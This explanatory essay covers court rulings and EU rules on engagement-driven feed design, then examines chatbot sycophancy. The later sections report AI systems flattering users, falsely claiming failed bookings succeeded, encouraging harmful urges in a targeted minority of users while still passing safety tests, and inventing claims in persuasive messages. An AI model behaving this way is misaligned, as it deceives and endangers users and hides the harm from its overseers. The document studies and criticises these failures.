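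On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed an attempt by Meta and TikTok to stop some of these claims early. It held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so Meta must wait for a final judgment before it can appeal on that ground. The court did not decide whether the claims are true. The trial judge had already ruled that Section 230 bars some allegations about features that are part of publishing other people's posts.

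### The free-speech objection to design claims

Free-speech critics of these verdicts say that a feed's design cannot be separated from its content. They argue that a speed filter is dangerous whatever people post, but endless scroll keeps people awake only if the posts interest them. If the harm depends on that interest, a company that pays damages for its "design" is really paying for showing people lawful material they wanted to see. A cautious company might respond by removing anything a lawyer could connect with a teenager's distress, including posts that help other teenagers with the same problem. The defendants in Los Angeles made a similar point, repeatedly objecting during the trial that the evidence was shifting from design to content.

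The strength of this objection depends on the feature. A researcher can show two groups the same posts, with autoplay for only one group. Any difference in sleep or viewing time is then an effect of autoplay, even though dull videos would have produced a smaller difference. The effect of notifications is even easier to separate from that of the posts, because notifications arrive when the user isn't looking at posts. The effect of ranking is the hardest to separate, because changing the ranking changes which posts people see. The objection is therefore weak against claims about notifications but strong against claims about the value function, which matters most for the objective.

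### New Mexico's two judgments

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, and the court split the case into two parts. In the first, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The judge told the jurors to count violations by estimating how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The jurors settled on 75,000, equal to about 38% of Instagram's monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million, which was for Meta's statements and omissions rather than for how it ranks posts.

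In the second part of New Mexico's case against Meta, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, considered whether the company had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as the right to clean air. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the state deliberately challenged Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than suing it as a publisher.

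On 6 August 2026, Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance by building its platforms to maximise engagement even where this damaged teenagers' health and safety. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may make the owner stop the pollution but not close the factory or change what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against the company, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. On whether social media harms teenagers, he preferred the state's experts to Meta's, who had said that the studies do not establish cause.

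According to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site*, Meta was liable even though other platforms contribute to the crisis and New Mexico's teenagers were already unusually vulnerable. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The amount covers five years, instead of the fifteen that the state's expert had proposed, and was reduced to reflect Meta's market share.

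He also ordered several changes for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- Meta must stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, with exceptions such as messages from people the user is connected to.
- It must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them.
- It must limit use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month in total.

The last of these allows ninety hours a month, or three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. It would affect the top 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users, who spend at least 290 minutes a day on the site, but they could still spend the rest of the evening on TikTok.

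### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

Biedscheid accepted that Meta could optimise for other goals and that algorithmic recommendations can draw users into harmful feedback loops, but he granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms.

The judge found the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He thought they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, like putting a factory in receivership to reduce its smoke. He also thought they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because they would directly change how Meta displays posts. He refused to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, partly on the same legal grounds and partly because Meta's competitors, which use the same features, were not parties to the case. He wrote that rules for the whole industry would have to come from the legislature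 or the executive.

The court held Meta liable for the effects of its design despite Section 230, but did not order a different ranking, partly because of that law. Autoplay and infinite scroll were also central to the Los Angeles verdict, so an American company may have to pay damages in one state for features that a judge in another state feels unable to forbid.

The first reason deserves more attention because it would remain even if Congress repealed Section 230. The state had also asked for a monitor to supervise Meta. Biedscheid refused, saying that a monitor normally measures known pollutants against set levels, whereas this one would have to decide which pollutants to test for and how much of each was acceptable. A court needs a measurable requirement, much as an engineer needs a number for each post, and neither has an agreed measure of attention, trust or development.

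The order restricts the recommender in one respect, by barring Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who is not already connected to it. In a 2019 internal study, Meta found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers, and an employee wrote in 2020 that its "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of violating connections between adults and minors. The new rule is a limit rather than a weighted term in the recommender's objective, and anyone with the data can check whether Meta has obeyed it. Courts seem much better placed to impose such a limit than to decide how much a comment should count in ranking.

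The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The five-year period for the changes stops running during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. The order also covers only one state. Neama Rahmani, a former federal prosecutor, argues in PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the rules need to be uniform and should come from Congress.

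### Is a personalised feed speech?

California has passed the kind of industry-wide rule that Biedscheid said he could not make. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main provisions of the law, SB 976. A platform may not give a minor an "addictive feed", meaning a personalised stream built from past behaviour, unless a parent gives verifiable consent. The law also caps a minor's default feed at an hour a day, and by 2027 platforms must assess which of their users are minors.

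Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal court to block these provisions, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026, the day before the New Mexico order. He agreed that moderation can be expressive, since a company that bans posts about self-harm is making a moral judgment. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not to express a view about cats. The Supreme Court had left this question open in *Moody*, where the majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to how users behave.

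The distinction between reflecting users' behavior and making editorial judgments is clear in theory but hard to apply to a real value function. X and YouTube, for instance, adjust their rankings for reasons other than predicted engagement. Suppose a platform lowers a post's score by 30 times the predicted probability that a user will select "see less". If engineers chose 30 because a test showed that it kept people on the app, the number looks like a reflection of users' behavior. If they chose it because they believe nobody should have to see unwelcome posts, it looks like an editorial judgment, even though the feed is the same.

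Davila's reasoning would also make it easier for a state to switch engagement ranking off than to require something better. A law requiring platforms to add a bridging term would impose a judgment about which posts deserve an audience, which is close to the kind of moral judgment he considered expressive. A company that adds quality terms voluntarily may likewise strengthen its claim to free speech. Some companies might therefore add such terms for legal protection, which would be welcome only if the terms had a real effect on the feed.

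Platforms' two main defences also conflict. They argue under Section 230 that posts are other people's speech, and under the First Amendment that the arrangement of those posts is their own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which Biedscheid cited, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own expressive activity and that Section 230 therefore did not protect it. If other courts follow both *Anderson* and Davila, a platform will lose one defence or the other, depending on whether its ranking counts as expression. Biedscheid, by contrast, treated both laws as obstacles to changing Meta's algorithm. Higher courts will probably have to choose between these views.

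Davila's ruling is preliminary, since he decided only that the companies were unlikely to win. He again refused to block the law in late August, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that the companies took their request to the Ninth Circuit in September. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) describes an early October filing in which California's attorney general told the court that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children.

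### Europe's duty to assess risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes platforms examine their own objectives. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how its design, including its recommender, might harm elections, public health, children and mental well-being, among other things. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, such as changing the recommender, and undergo an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

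Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the regulator does not choose a recommender's weights, but it can reject a company's reasons for choosing them. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission issued preliminary findings on Meta in July. Neither set of findings establishes a violation, because a company can examine the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

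The flexibility of this approach is both its strength and its main problem. "Systemic risk" is at least as vague as the requests that Biedscheid turned down, and the company that profits from a ranking writes the first assessment of its dangers. A regulator that can call a feed a risk to public debate could also use that power against a feed that favours the government's critics. Independent audits and appeals to the courts reduce that danger but slow the process.

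The Act also requires these large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which broadly means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The right this gives users is limited, because platforms need not make that version the default or show posts in chronological order. A platform could show everyone the posts with the most clicks that day, which would remove personalisation but keep engagement as the objective.

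Small design details can also make the right to choose a non-profiled feed worthless, because few people will keep changing a setting that resets itself. Facebook and Instagram had returned users to the profiled feed after they chose the non-profiled one. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice last.

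### What each legal tool changes

The table sorts the legal measures by what they act on.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Access | New Mexico's 90-hour limit | None |
| Features | No notifications at night or during school | None |
| Defaults | California's ban on personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent | Removes it for some users, without saying what should replace it |
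| Payments | The $6 million verdict in Los Angeles, and $942 million in New Mexico | None directly, but the company may change it to avoid further claims |
| Risk assessment | The EU's Digital Services Act | The company must examine it and may have to change it |
| The ranking itself | New Mexico's ban on recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults | Adds one fixed limit |

None of these measures specifies what a company must maximise. The ones that come closest, in Europe and California, have the least settled legal force.

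Making a company pay for harm is the least intrusive way to influence its objective, because the company can still choose the cheapest way to reduce that harm. But this works only if a better design lowers the bill, as with a pollution tax, where a factory that halves its smoke pays half as much. Meta owes $567 million for the New Mexico fund whether its ranking improves or gets worse over the next five years, so that payment gives it no incentive to improve. The threat of future lawsuits gives a better incentive, provided that juries can recognise an improvement. A company could give them evidence by keeping some users on an older ranking and surveying both groups. But the study might also reveal harm that plaintiffs could use, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage companies from running it.

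Defaults have a large effect because most people don't change them, and those who disagree can still opt out. Under California's law, though, parents make that choice for their children, and a tired parent may approve a consent form with as little thought as most people give to cookie notices. If minors got a chronological feed instead, it would probably take up less of their time, but in the 2020 Facebook experiment that kind of feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources.

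Rules on access and features are the easiest to enforce. They can limit the harm from a poor objective by reducing the time users are exposed to it, but they don't change the objective. For example, a 15-year-old in New Mexico will get no notifications while she sleeps, but Instagram will use the same formula as before to choose what she sees at breakfast.

The New Mexico order also requires Meta to keep its research library open to outside researchers. University oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies and which projects have merit. The order does not let these researchers run experiments on the feed. Still, the provision may influence the objective more in the long run than its size suggests, because it lets people outside Meta look for the measurable standard that the court could not find.

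## Do chatbots trained on user approval repeat the problem?

Chatbots, like recommender systems, lack a measurable standard, and hundreds of millions of people now ask them for advice. Their developers also need a metric to optimize. Two of the metrics they use, whether users approve of an answer and whether they come back, are also used for feeds.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user approval enters ChatGPT's training. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves, much as the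 weights in a value function shape a feed.

In an invented example, someone asks whether to put her savings into a café that serves only soggy cereal. Engineers have just added a term for approval to an existing quality score:

reward = quality score + w × chance of a thumbs-up

| Response | Quality score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
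| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.5. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click because the user gives it after reading the answer. In that respect it resembles the surveys that platforms use to correct for impulsive clicking. If a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups goes wrong, that suggests stated approval can mislead, as impulsive clicks can.

Return visits matter later, when a company decides which version to release. OpenAI tries a promising version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, the answers they prefer and their patterns of use. In the terms used earlier for feeds, approval is part of the value function and return visits are part of the launch objective.

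### Selecting posts and writing answers

A feed can show only what somebody has already posted, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so it can always produce another flattering one. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, the platform chooses the metric and creators decide how many tricks to use. A chatbot's developer instead trains the chatbot directly on the metric. Most answers also have only one reader, so other users can't rate them or attach a note.

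This makes the problem easier to fix in one way. A developer can give its chatbot new instructions overnight, while a platform that wants calmer posts has to wait for people to write them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained of absurd flattery. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please.

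OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, it explained in more detail that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

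OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users, liked the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It later called that decision wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

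OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to let some volunteers try new versions early. It had already said in its first account that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that the version of ChatGPT chosen for release, called HH internally, stood out in an A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. After the release, a user jokingly asked about a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

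The new rating signal can't fully explain the sycophancy, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged. OpenAI's accounts report no experiment that removed only the ratings, so any estimate of how much they contributed rests on the company's judgment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

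The harm is also hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases justify concern, but they cannot show how many of these people would have avoided a crisis if the chatbot had flattered them less.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Experiments with simulated users can isolate the effect of approval, but they are less realistic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to other language models, which played users and rated its answers. After each round, they trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

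Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four of their settings:

- **Therapy:** the chatbot encouraged users to act on urges such as taking drugs.
- **Bookings:** when its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice:** it left out the drawbacks of a harmful act that users were considering.
- **Politics:** it agreed strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

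In these tests every simulated user could reward bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Some invented approval rates show why training favours this result:

| The chatbot encourages harmful urges in | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
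|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Everybody | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would score very badly on this metric, but encouraging only the 2% scores highest. An A/B test would show a small improvement, and a reviewer who read a hundred random conversations would find about two bad ones. Vulnerable users may be rarer still. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That would be about 560,000 people, but only about seven in a test of 10,000 users.

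Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests had already failed to detect most of the problem. When only 2% of users were persuadable, the harmful model scored the same as the original.

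The second remedy, having another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, worked better. It often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched to a subtler deception that still earned approval. It stopped inventing successful bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather, so that its failed tool would not matter.

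These experiments show what training on approval can produce when some users reward harm, but not how many real users do. The researchers wrote the simulated users' reactions and concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but all of them are much less capable than today's best. The targeting result is the most relevant to real products because targeting requires only a few persuadable users and some information about each person, which a chatbot with a memory of past conversations has.

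### Winning customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience instead of private advice. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In the version shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

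The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one minus 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that another language model judged to misrepresent the product or spread disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
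| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model invented a claim that a watch case was made of silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the news story was at least 78. The largest increase was in the social media task, where Qwen's rate of deception nearly tripled. Llama gained approval in the same task while becoming less deceptive, so the trade-off between approval and truthfulness is not inevitable.

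The paper's abstract makes the pattern look neater than it is by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the figures come from two different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% sales increase, deception rose by 5.7%. The absolute changes in deceptive marketing are also tiny, since an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% means about three more misleading pitches among 1,024.

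The simulated audience also limits the result, because its members saw only the two messages and could not check a claim against the product or the news story. Real customers might send back a case that turned out not to be silicone, and El and Zou accept that people with outside knowledge may penalise fabrication. The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience members. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

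Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the simulated result and shows that the persuasive gain was real. Very few of the pitches were deceptive, so the result doesn't show that deception produced the gain. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that training on an audience's choices can make a model less honest when the audience can't check what it reads.

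### Scoring a chatbot by who comes back

Developers can also predict return visits before any user has seen a new version. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, a September 2026 paper, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta describe such a system for a deployed assistant. They trained a classifier on past conversations to estimate whether a user would start a new session within six hours of the last one. Each candidate version answers 4,832 fixed prompts, and the classifier scores the answers. To predict the result of a seven-day A/B test, a formula combines this score with three other features, including whether the candidate belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the current version.

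The researchers checked the formula on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Engagement clearly differed in 68 of the comparisons, and the formula predicted 58 of these correctly and none in the wrong direction. The classifier's score alone predicted 24 correctly and 31 in the wrong direction. But nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between different capability tiers. Within a tier, the formula predicted 25 of 33 clear differences correctly, and the classifier's score alone predicted 23.

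Meta's staff use the predictions to decide which training checkpoints (saved stages of a model) and which standing instructions to A/B test. Li and colleagues warn that the target "is not user welfare" and may reward needlessly long interaction. They point out that a user's return within six hours may mean that the assistant was useful or that it wasn't. For example, someone who follows its instructions for fixing a leaking tap may well return within the hour if the tap still leaks.

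The researchers therefore say that the score should never decide whether a version launches, which is right but only partly solves the problem. If a version that settles questions at the first attempt gets a low score, it may never reach the test that could show its benefits. They acknowledge that the system could discard helpful versions, and recommend that people review the low scorers. But reviewers would need some other measure of benefit to identify the helpful ones.

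### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as evidence of usefulness.

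The first aim is better than anything in a typical feed's formula, but it is harder to measure than return visits. As with feeds, some of those visits may come from dependence. MIT Media Lab reports from joint research with OpenAI that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use it more, but it is a reason not to count every return visit as a success.

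Competition adds to the pressure, as it does among social platforms. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. A spokesperson described the company's aim as "healthy engagement".

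A developer can instead measure sycophancy directly. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted results from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to disagree and gave praise only where it was due in conversations where people had asked for personal guidance. Overall, 9% of these conversations were classified as sycophantic, but the figure was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The overall figure alone would not show this difference, and users can seldom check the answers they get on these two subjects.

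Advertising gives a developer a new reason to want long conversations. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to put trust ahead of revenue and repeated that it does not optimise for time spent. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisements help pay for free and low-cost access, and that people can avoid them by paying more or accepting a more limited free service.

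According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses advertisements based partly on the current conversation, and advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. A subscriber pays the same whether she needs one answer or ten, but when advertisers pay by the view, ten answers offer more places for an advertisement than one. Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged OpenAI's promise about time spent harder to keep than its other promises on advertising. Reece (2026), in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, expected advertising revenue to make it hard not to optimise for more advertisements. Both are predictions about incentives, and neither source offers evidence that OpenAI has changed its training to sell more advertisements.

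The promise is also narrower than it sounds, because a company can ignore time spent and still favour whatever brings people back each day. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* proposes that regulators require independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise advertisements and those who shape the model's behaviour. These measures could keep advertisers from influencing answers, but they would do less to stop a company from optimising for return visits. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI had already chosen a flattering model partly on the basis of return visits before ChatGPT carried any advertisements.
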